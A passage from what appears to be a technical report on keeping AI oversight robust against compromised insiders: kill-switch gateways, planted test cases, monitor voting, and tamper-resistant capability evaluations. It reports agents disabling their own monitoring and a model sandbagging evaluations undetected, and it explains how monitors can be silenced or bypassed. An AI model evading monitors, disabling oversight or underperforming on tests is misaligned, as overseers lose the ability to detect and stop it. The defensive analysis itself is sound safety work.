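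OpenAI announced such a system in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that connects every research workload and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When that job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all affected requests until the service returns. This rule covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company is extending it to other research.

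Such a gateway can stop a workload's author, who cannot opt out of it. Protecting against Control Room's own administrator is harder. Software can easily detect that a service has stopped responding, but an altered service might keep answering "allowed" to every request. To guard against this, a lab could make its model servers require a fresh list of stopped jobs, signed by machines under different administrators. One person could add a job to the list, but removing a job would take two people.

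A script that an agent has already started may keep running after the model is cut off, so a full stop also has to reach the agent's processes and network connections. Someone who copied the weights to another server could bypass the gateway. Encrypting the weights so that only attested servers behind the gateway can decrypt them would make this harder.

OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. An outage of Control Room would still halt research and put engineers under pressure to open a bypass, so a bypass should require two people to open it and should expire automatically.

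OpenAI's monitoring of a customer's agents depends on which interface and features the customer's program uses. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for software developers, the system can stop a conversation automatically only if the program uses certain features that identify the conversation as continuing. Otherwise, it can only raise alerts. It does not cover requests through another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks apply there. A developer could therefore lose this monitoring by choosing an interface for unrelated reasons. The system also reviews actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may already be complete when the stop arrives. OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

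### Planted cases that should raise an alert

The safety team can check whether a monitor has been silenced or just has nothing to report by using *seeded* test cases, which are recorded or invented transcripts of misconduct that the team slips into the ordinary stream. No agent carries out the actions in them. If an expected alert does not arrive, something has failed between the collection of transcripts and the delivery of alerts, so one test covers four of the five parts.

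Suppose a working monitor catches 80% of planted cases. One missing alert is weak evidence of silencing, but the monitor would miss five in a row only 0.2^5, or 0.03%, of the time. A team that planted five cases a day, and suspected silencing only when the monitor missed all five, would raise a false alarm less than once in eight years.

Partial silencing is harder to detect. If an administrator raised the threshold so that the monitor caught only 60% of the cases, the team would need about 54 cases to distinguish this from the normal rate with a 5% chance of error either way. It would need far fewer if it scored each case beforehand on its own approved copy of the monitor. A case that scores 72 on that copy should raise an alert when the threshold is 70. If the monitor's scores are exactly repeatable, one missing alert is enough to start an investigation.

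An administrator might instead exempt one agent out of 200. If the team planted each case under a randomly chosen agent's name, it would need about 600 cases for a 95% chance of testing the exempt one. Planting one case under each agent's name, in random order, would take only 200 cases and would be certain to include it.

The tests only work if the administrator cannot recognise them. If the tests arrive at nine every morning, a compromised administrator can let the alerts they trigger through and suppress the rest. The safety team should therefore write new cases regularly and plant them at random times. It should also publish a commitment to each case in advance, so that nobody can later dismiss a real incident as a test.

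AI could supply many of the new cases. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared its results with human submissions to the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days rather than the weeks or months the bounties had taken. Those classifiers judge conversations, so the result may not fully apply to transcripts of agents at work.

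OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. Such tests measure how well a monitor recognises misconduct. They can also reveal whether the monitor's administrator has silenced it, but only if they run unannounced through the live system and someone else counts the alerts.

Planted cases also help to interpret a check that finds nothing. Anthropic used to review samples of its post-training data, which is used in the later stages of a model's training, for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. It stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a recent rerun again flagged nothing. The data may well be clean, or the review may have missed the same problems as the other checks. Planting a few violations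 in the samples would help show which explanation is right.

### Alerts that reach more than one team

When OpenAI's monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because a team cannot keep the work going by responding slowly, but it still relies on people to follow it. A gateway could enforce the rule by stopping the job after 30 minutes unless two teams had signed a statement that the alert was false.

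Paging three teams gives little protection if one service delivers all the messages, since its administrator can block them all. The monitor should number its alerts consecutively and send each one through two services with different administrators. A team that receives alerts 411 and 413 knows that 412 is missing. If teams that use different services also compare their latest numbers every evening, they will notice when the last alert reached only one of them.

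When an alert goes to two teams, each may leave it to the other. The lab can avoid this by making one team responsible for investigating and requiring the other to sign before anyone closes the alert.

An auditor or board member outside the monitoring teams could also receive alerts, without having access to confidential transcripts. The alerts that OpenAI offers its customers have a suitable format, because each message contains only an identifier and someone with the right permission looks up the details separately. OpenAI warns that these alerts do not provide a complete audit history. But if the alerts were numbered consecutively, an outsider who could read nothing else could still ask why a particular alert had not been closed.

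### How many monitors should agree

A lab could also run several monitors under different administrators and combine their verdicts. Suppose the monitors' errors are independent, and each monitor misses 20% of bad transcripts and falsely flags 1% of innocent ones.

If two monitors each miss 20% of bad transcripts, and their misses are independent, a lab that acts when either one flags a transcript misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad transcripts. If an administrator silences one monitor, the lab depends on the other and misses 20%.

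If it runs three monitors and acts only when at least two agree, it misses a bad transcript when all three miss it or only one catches it:

0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 10.4%

With one monitor silenced, both of the others have to flag the transcript. They do so 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the lab misses 36%.

Requiring agreement has looked worse so far, but it helps against flooding, an attack in which an administrator makes a monitor flag everything. If one flag is enough, every false flag counts, but if two monitors must agree, a false flag from the compromised monitor counts only when another monitor flags the same item.

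| Rule | Bad transcripts missed | Missed with one monitor silenced | False alarms | False alarms with one monitor flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Either of two | 4% | 20% | 2% | 100% |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 4% | 3% | 100% |
| Two of three | 10% | 36% | 0.03% | 2% |

On a night with 10,000 transcripts, ten of them bad, the either-of-two rule would catch between nine and ten of the bad ones on average and raise about 200 false alarms. The two-of-three rule would catch about nine and raise three false alarms.

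Acting on any single flag suits a lab that mainly fears a silenced monitor, for example because one missed theft of weights would be irreversible. Requiring two flags is better where flags stop work automatically and a saboteur might want to cause stops. A lab with three monitors can combine the rules by sending every flag to a person but stopping a job automatically only when at least two monitors flag it. An administrator who controlled one monitor could then waste reviewers' time with false flags, but could not trigger an automatic stop with that monitor alone or hide a transcript that another monitor had flagged.

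The 36% figure applies only if the silenced monitor returns false low scores. If it returns nothing, the gateway can treat the missing score as a flag. The two-of-three rule then misses 4% of bad transcripts, with a false alarm rate of 2%. To avoid triggering that flag, an attacker would have to forge low scores, which planted cases and attestation can expose.

These percentages are optimistic because real monitors tend to miss some of the same things, as a later section explains. Miss rates can also change with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab should therefore measure its monitors' miss rates again before relying on them for a new model.

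Each monitor in a sequence examines only what the previous one escalates, so the monitors do not act as independent votes. OpenAI's monitoring has four automated layers. The first uses *activation probes*, small detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token. The probes escalate possible problems to an AI reviewer, and the later layers investigate further. This saves computing, but a case reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. If each layer passed on 95% of the real problems it received, only 0.95^4, or about 81%, would reach a person. An administrator who disabled the probes would also leave the later layers with nothing to examine. Sending a random sample of transcripts straight to a later layer would help reveal the tampering.

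### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It did not monitor every training run or other job in which a model used tools. In August it announced that monitoring was now mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. After finding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. In September it added monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools.

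OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning. If the alert and the teams' response each took the full 30 minutes and Control Room took 35 seconds, an agent could continue for about an hour after the first detection. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring system can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, which would shorten the delay.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Three complete copies of such a system would add about 60%, which may be a bigger obstacle to voting among monitors than any technical difficulty. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out the overall overhead.

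In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents doing routine work had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two changes to enforcement that the company announced in response. OpenAI already required Auto-Review, an automated reviewer, for all internal use of its coding tool Codex, and has now instructed it specifically to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a *safety case* for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured and evidence-based arguments about risk, and presents them as a standard the company is still working towards.

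The planned termination rule is the stronger of these measures. Auto-Review can block an attempt only if it recognises it, and a reviewer can be wrong. A gateway that serves only approved categories of workload gives no output to a job without approved monitoring, so it doesn't need to recognise attempts. The protection then depends on who approves the safety cases. If the team that wants to run a workload can also approve its safety case, one compromised manager could still exempt that workload.

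Anthropic's broader goal is to move toward what it calls "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, it wants to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated its models' training. The plan would go well beyond the partial coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August, and would extend monitoring from agents to the people who could tamper with them.

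Central records make it easier to connect events in different systems. An employee's unusual login may seem unimportant until an analyst sees that a training file changed ten minutes later. But central records also let a compromised administrator alter the evidence in one place, and the published goal leaves open who will run the records and the analysis. Without witnesses or a second writer, "eyes on everything" could depend on one team's honesty.

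Anthropic removes details from the public version of its safety roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the complete version. Removing those details doesn't protect against a disloyal employee, so the monitoring has to work even when the person being monitored knows how it works. Wide internal access also means many people could notice if someone quietly dropped a safeguard.

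### Borrowing another company's monitor

A lab could also use a rival's model to monitor its own agents. The rival's model would probably miss somewhat different things than the lab's models do, and the lab's administrators could not retrain it. If another party ran it, even the lab's chief executive would have trouble switching it off unnoticed.

This is difficult because both companies need confidentiality. The monitored lab would have to show the monitor its most sensitive work, including unpublished research and customers' data. The rival would have to put its model where the lab might steal the weights or use the model to speed up its own research instead of for monitoring.

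In one proposed arrangement, the monitored lab sends its transcripts or code to a server run by a third party, and a rival sends its model's weights with instructions to only flag catastrophic actions. As with the sealed auditing model in the previous section, both companies would rely on attestation, and the program would return only a yes or no for each transcript. Ten thousand such answers total 1,250 bytes, too little to carry much of either company's secrets, although the lab would still learn something from each answer about how the rival's model judges its work.

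A yes-or-no answer gives the safety team little to investigate. The server could store a fuller explanation that only the monitored lab could open, but the lab could then use the explanations as research help, which is what the rival wanted to prevent. Limiting the length and number of explanations would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The rival might also misuse its position. If its monitor could stop a competitor's training, the rival would have a commercial reason to flag everything. It could also let sabotage through by hiding a flaw in the monitor. The outside monitor should therefore be able to alert people on its own, but need another monitor's agreement before stopping any work.

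A cheaper alternative is for the lab's security team to run a model whose weights another developer has published. No transcripts would leave the lab, and no rival would have to trust the lab with its secrets. The published model might be weaker than the agents it monitors, and the security team would still answer to the lab's management.

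## Evaluation results that one party cannot change

Monitors check agents already at work, while evaluations test a new model before the lab decides whether to release it. In the imaginary lab, the evaluation lead could mislead the release approvers by changing one score.

Suppose the lab wants to know whether a new model can break into computer systems without human help. It runs a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, in which a higher score means a more dangerous model. The model attempts 200 hacking tasks, and the lab repeats the whole set five times because the model's answers vary. The lab will release the model only if it solves at most 20% of the tasks on average. An evaluation lead who wants the model released therefore has to lower the score, while someone who wants to block the release has to raise it.

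| Step | How one person could change the outcome | Main safeguard | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Pick tasks that earlier versions failed | Random draw from a pool fixed beforehand | Prevented, if the pool is sound |
| Custody of secret tasks | Leak them to the people training the model | Outside custodian, or a secure enclave | Prevented while custody holds |
| Identity of the model | Test a weaker version | Hash of the weights in a public log, checked by an attested server | Prevented |
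| The run | Allow too little time, break a tool, or repeat until the score is low | Logged settings, a reference model and a register of runs | Detected |
| Grading | Mark successes as failures | Two independent graders | Prevented |
| Aggregation | Drop a run or exclude awkward answers | Release gate recomputes the score from the register | Prevented |
| Decision rule | Raise the limit after seeing the score | Commitment before the first run | Detected |
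| Publication | Report a different number, or nothing | Dated public record that cites the runs | Detected |

### Fixing the rules before the first run

The lab first writes a plan that specifies the task pool, the model's hash, the number of runs, the grading rules, the scoring formula and the 20% limit. It then records a commitment to the plan in a public log, so nobody can later raise the limit unnoticed.

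Several proposals for better evaluation reports include similar requirements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a developer to say which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to register their thresholds and decision rules before the run and to document any deviations.

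Because a commitment hides its contents, the evaluation lead could log ten commitments to ten different limits and later open only the one that suits the results. To prevent this, the safety team should receive the plan when the lab logs it, and the release gate should accept only the first plan logged for each model and evaluation.

The plan also has to cover routine problems such as tool crashes, because they can decide the result. Suppose the model solves 38 of 200 tasks, and the tools crash during 20 of the others. If the lab counts crashes as failures, the score is 38/200, or 19%, and the model passes. If the lab excludes those tasks, the score is 38/180, or 21%, and the model fails. For this reason, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to decide in advance how they will treat malformed, refused and filtered responses.

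The choice of harness can matter even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Both scores are correct. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the plan should specify the strongest harness that a capable attacker could plausibly build, because a weaker one would make the model look safer than it is.

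### Drawing the tasks and keeping them secret

An evaluation lead who can choose 200 tasks from a pool of 2,000 can choose ones that earlier models failed. *Public randomness* takes away that choice:

1. The pool's custodian numbers the tasks and logs a commitment to them. The lab logs the hash of the model's weights.
2. The plan names a future event that will produce an unpredictable public number, such as a particular lottery draw the following week.
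3. After the draw, a program hashes the winning number together with each task's number and selects the 200 tasks with the lowest hashes.

Anyone with the winning number can repeat the third step. The lead cannot ask for another draw, because the plan allows only one. If the lab trusts no public source, several parties can each commit to a secret number, then reveal their numbers and combine them. The last party to reveal could calculate the outcome first and then refuse to reveal its number, so each party should start by splitting its number into threshold shares that the others can use to recover it.

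Random selection makes the score less precise. If the model can reliably solve 20% of the pool, a draw of 200 tasks will give a score within about five percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. Drawing 800 tasks reduces the margin to about two points.

An outside organisation should hold the evaluation tasks until the lab has committed to the model's weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the tasks before finishing the model could train it to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. Even after the lab commits, testing the model through its owner's ordinary interface shows the owner every task, so the outside organisation has to replace the tasks afterwards or run the test in a way that keeps them hidden.

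### A register of every run

The five runs produce these results:

| Run | Tasks solved out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 39 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 35 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 49 | 24.5% |
| 5 | 42 | 21.0% |

The model succeeded in 201 of 1,000 attempts, or 20.1%, so the lab should not release it. If the evaluation lead drops run 4, the score becomes 152 of 800, or 19.0%, and the model passes. The remaining results are all genuine, and the approvers have no reason to suspect anything.

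A *run register* is a numbered list of every evaluation run, which the lab keeps in a transparency log with outside witnesses. It could work like this:

1. Before each run, the pipeline logs the next run number with hashes of the plan, the weights and the settings.
2. The model gateway accepts evaluation requests only from a run with proof of its entry in the register.
3. When the run ends, the pipeline logs a hash of the transcripts and grades under the same number.
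4. The release gate recomputes the score from every run in the register and refuses to open if any are missing.

The lead can report only runs 1, 2, 3 and 5, but the register also contains run 4. If the lead never logs its result, the entry stays open, which keeps the gate shut. Claiming that run 4 crashed doesn't help the lead either, if the plan requires someone who has not seen the scores to confirm the crash from the gateway's own record. Any replacement run gets a new number, and the old entry remains.

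The register has to record each run before it starts, because a register of finished runs would let the lead stop any run that was going badly and try again without leaving a record. If a model has a 20% chance of scoring below the limit in one evaluation, someone who can secretly run the evaluation five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one passing result.

The lead could still rehearse on another server with a copy of the weights. Secret tasks make rehearsal less useful, since the lead would have to practise on different ones.

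### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting has already caused a public dispute. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

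To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the benefit of choosing the best of many versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

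LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The leaderboard's operators say any company could test private versions, under a policy public since March 2024. They point out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlapped. By their own analysis, testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new users vote. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, makes the same case. It distinguishes picking a version that is actually better, which it considers part of a benchmark's purpose, from picking one that scored higher by luck.

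LMArena is right that the gap between the identical copies' scores could easily be chance, but a company that reports only its best result exploits that chance. Willison objected that LMArena's initial reply did not address this problem, since companies could still publish only their best score.

LMArena's defence is much weaker for release decisions. Fresh votes keep correcting a leaderboard score after a model's launch, but a lab may never repeat a dangerous-capability evaluation once the model is on sale. Choosing between versions is also harder to defend on a danger test, because the chosen version may be just as dangerous but happen to fail these particular tasks, whereas on a leaderboard the choice may find a better model.

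Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, which would amount to a run register. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the leaderboard would label its scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would help correct scores that were high by luck, but readers would still not learn how the rejected versions had performed.

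### Two graders and a rule for disagreement

In run 5 the model solved 42 tasks. A dishonest grader who marked ten of these as failures would lower the score from 21% to 16%. If two graders from different teams worked separately, the honest one would still mark nearly all ten as solved. Each grader should log a commitment to their grades before seeing the other's, so that neither can copy the other's grades or adjust their own in response.

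The plan then needs a rule for when graders disagree. The cautious rule counts a task as solved if either grader says so. Then a dishonest grader cannot lower the score alone, but can still raise it and block a safe model. Sending each disagreement to a third grader protects against both, but takes more staff time. The lab should also count the disagreements. If two graders usually differ on three tasks in 200 and now differ on 13, somebody should find out why before the score reaches the approvers.

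Some hacking tasks can be graded without human judgement, because the model succeeds only if it finds a secret string hidden in the target system. The grading program then needs protection. Two teams can each run their own copy of the program on the same transcripts, and any difference in the results would need an explanation.

### A rerun by a second organisation

A second organisation could repeat the evaluation on the same model with the same plan. The two scores will differ slightly even if both organisations are honest. If each evaluation consists of 1,000 independent attempts and the model's true success rate is 20%, the scores will differ by more than 3.5 percentage points about 5% of the time. Using new tasks would widen this range.

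A rerun can therefore expose large changes, such as a substituted model or a broken tool that halved the score. It probably would not expose the omission of run 4, which moved the score by only 1.1 points. A lab needs the register to detect small manipulations of the record, and the rerun to detect false results that the pipeline recorded accurately.

The plan should also say what happens when the two organisations get different results. For a dangerous capability, the higher score should stand until they find the cause of the difference, because otherwise the lab could keep the result it prefers.

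### Scores that changed after publication

Many wrong scores are honest mistakes. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. An older OpenAI model's score on a hacking evaluation rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might restore the 5.5% figure, because the 11.5% figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

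OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Some changes raised a rival's scores, which is some evidence against simple manipulation. But readers could not tell whether each new number corrected an error or was chosen from several runs. They knew about the changes only because a web archive, which OpenAI did not control, had kept its own copies of the earlier versions.

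Later that month OpenAI made a more formal correction. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's safety, the company revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because the earlier evaluations were misconfigured. The entry includes neither the old scores nor details of the misconfiguration. If each score were published with its run numbers, a correction could add new runs beside the old ones, and outsiders could see what had changed.

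A similar error in a dangerous-capability evaluation could be serious, because a dangerous model may look safe if one of its tools is broken. The lab can guard against this by running an older *reference model* through the same pipeline on the same day. If the reference model normally solves 12% of the tasks but now solves 4%, the set-up is probably at fault. The check also makes it harder to sabotage the settings, as long as the saboteur cannot tell which model is being tested.

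Public reports rarely contain enough detail to show whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Closing this gap requires auditors with access to non-public records, as a later section discusses.

### Running the test inside sealed hardware

The safeguards so far depend on several people seeing the tasks, the model or both. Trusted execution environments, described earlier and also called *secure enclaves*, could let two organisations run an evaluation together without revealing their secrets to each other.

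*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud. The developer and the auditor each verify an attestation of an enclave's software. The developer then sends the enclave encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it encrypted tasks and grading code. The enclave runs the evaluation and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and tasks to the final score. That statement goes into a transparency log. Later, another enclave can serve the model to customers and prove that each answer came from the model that received that score.

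The researchers tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU, so the model produced only 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Most of the difference came from using CPUs, since running the model on them cost about 22 times as much as on a GPU even without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubled that cost. Schnabl and colleagues thought that a version with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

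The model's weights were compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. The protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, so a developer can test the compressed model and sell the full one. This would be risky for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the weaker compressed model might stay under a limit that the full model exceeds.

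The prototype also needs a register that logs each run before it starts. Its current log records results that the enclave publishes, but the design does not defend against someone who blocks the enclave's communications. A developer could also audit many versions of a model before choosing one to release. The register would make both blocked results and repeated audits visible.

### Trials in which neither side sees the other's secrets

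A 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic showed that the basic arrangement worked on GPUs. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as a small-scale test. GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and the data was five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

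*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in August 2026 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The tests hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. One evaluation used prompts that no model had processed before, from a reserve held by the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted these prompts and evaluated the outputs. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another evaluation with its own secret prompts about harmful content.

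The evaluation code can contain secrets, so each organisation may black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave. Both organisations must approve the code before it runs. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

The trial fell short of this design in some respects. Removing Google's proprietary functions from the model's software would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the exact operating system image, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The trial therefore protected the prompts better against a curious researcher at Google DeepMind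 than against Google as a whole.

The extra computing may no longer be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5%, though they did not measure it themselves. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Leading models also need many GPUs, and connecting enclaves across a large cluster is still future work.

Even with enclaves, an evaluation needs two graders. If one organisation grades the outputs alone, a compromised employee there can still change the score.

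### Proving a score mathematically

Zero-knowledge proofs could verify an evaluation without trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to prove that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on a public test. A customer could later demand proof that an answer came from the same model.

In 2024 this was practical only for tiny models. Each proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and each token the model wrote required a separate proof. At that rate, one machine would need about 176 years to prove 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each.

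Progress since then has been fast. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100. At that rate, the same 1,000 answers would take about ten and a half hours. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than the 2024 system zkLLM, partly because of faster hardware, but its proofs do not yet hide the weights.

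*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol designed specifically for audits. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves the score. The developer sees the test only after committing to the weights, too late to change the model, but the auditor cannot reuse that test on the next model. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds.

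Results from hacking evaluations are harder to prove than those from question-and-answer tests because the model uses tools. South and colleagues explain that proving a model's code works, without revealing the code, would also require proving that the code was executed. For an agent that spends hours attacking a simulated network, enclaves and reruns are more realistic for now.

### Correct scores that still mislead

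South and colleagues concede that a proof of a score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the pool contains only textbook exercises, so will any random draw from it, and the register will record a score that reveals little about real attacks. Public commitments may even make a poor test look more authoritative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that independent evaluators should judge the design of a test, including whether it has enough cases and covers the right ones. In the imaginary lab, someone outside the evaluation team should approve the pool and be free to add tasks before the lab commits to it.

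A model may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. If a model did this on its own, the hashes would match, both graders would agree, and a second organisation would probably get the same low score. Secret tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it may still recognise that it is being tested.

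The lab can check the evaluation score against the model's ordinary work. If the lab's monitors record the model finding serious software flaws in that work, but the model fails easier tasks in the evaluation, the approvers should not rely on the score. This check works only after the lab has started using the model internally, and it would not catch a model that hides its ability in both places.

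## When supposedly independent parties fail together

A second grader, a fifth key holder or a seventh witness adds protection only if the event that compromises one party does not also compromise the others. Most of the percentages in earlier sections depend on this assumption. A *common-cause failure* is a single event that compromises several supposedly independent parties at once.

The earlier 3-of-5 key, with a 5% risk per holder, had a 0.12% chance of misuse if the compromises were independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each holder's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a flaw in signing software that they all use. Each holder's total risk is still about 5%, but 0.5% is shared and 4.5% is the holder's own. The attacker succeeds if the shared event happens, or if it doesn't and at least three holders fall separately:

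0.5% + 99.5% × 0.085% ≈ 0.58%

The risk is now about five times as high, although no single holder has become less reliable. A lab that assessed its holders one at a time would not notice the difference. Adding holders barely helps:

| Rule | All risk independent | A tenth of each holder's risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.58% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.50% |
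| 7-of-13 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

If the lab kept five holders but cut the shared part from a tenth of the risk to a fiftieth, the total would fall to 0.21%, which is lower than with thirteen holders. A lab is unlikely to know its shared fraction, but it can look for shared causes and remove them.

### One display for every signer

In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft at the time. The wallet required at least three signatures, and authorized signers supplied all of them.

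*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit's signers reviewed transfers on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe. The thieves compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. It worked normally until the signers went to approve a transfer from the targeted wallet. It then showed them a routine transfer but sent them a different request to sign, and their signatures gave the thieves control of the wallet. The security firm Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. An audit of the signers and their keys would therefore probably have found nothing wrong.

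The signers' wallets could have given them a second view of the request, but much of it would have appeared as unreadable code. One field did differ from its value in an ordinary transfer, which meant that Bybit's wallet would run outside code with the wallet's own authority. But Bybit had legitimately approved a similar-looking request the month before.

Rivas and colleagues recommend separate signing devices that display requests in readable form, which can help even if an attacker fully controls the signer's laptop. They also suggest an internal service that checks each request against fixed policies, and a simpler wallet that can make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed. An AI lab could apply all three ideas to its release key. The signing device would show the model's name and hash, a separate service would reject any hash missing from the evaluation register, and the key could authorise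 only releases. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no more than two holders should rely on the same display.

### One owner for most of the keys

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022 its *bridge*, which held money that players had moved from another blockchain, released funds only if five of nine *validators* signed. On 23 March thieves forged withdrawals of 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* puts the total at about $600 million.

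Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine validators, so anyone who broke into its systems needed only one more signature. The fifth came from the Axie DAO, a group set up to support the game. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a period of heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to a company statement quoted by The Block.

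The five-signature rule therefore required an attacker to compromise only two parties, because one company held four of the keys. The forgotten permission reduced that to one. A list of who held each key would have shown the company's four keys but not the permission, because the DAO still had its own key. The lab's list must also include everyone who can make a key sign, and temporary permissions should expire automatically.

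Ronin's *Community Alert* says that the company discovered the theft only six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis later planned to have 100 validators, but more validators help only if different parties control them.

### One log counted several times

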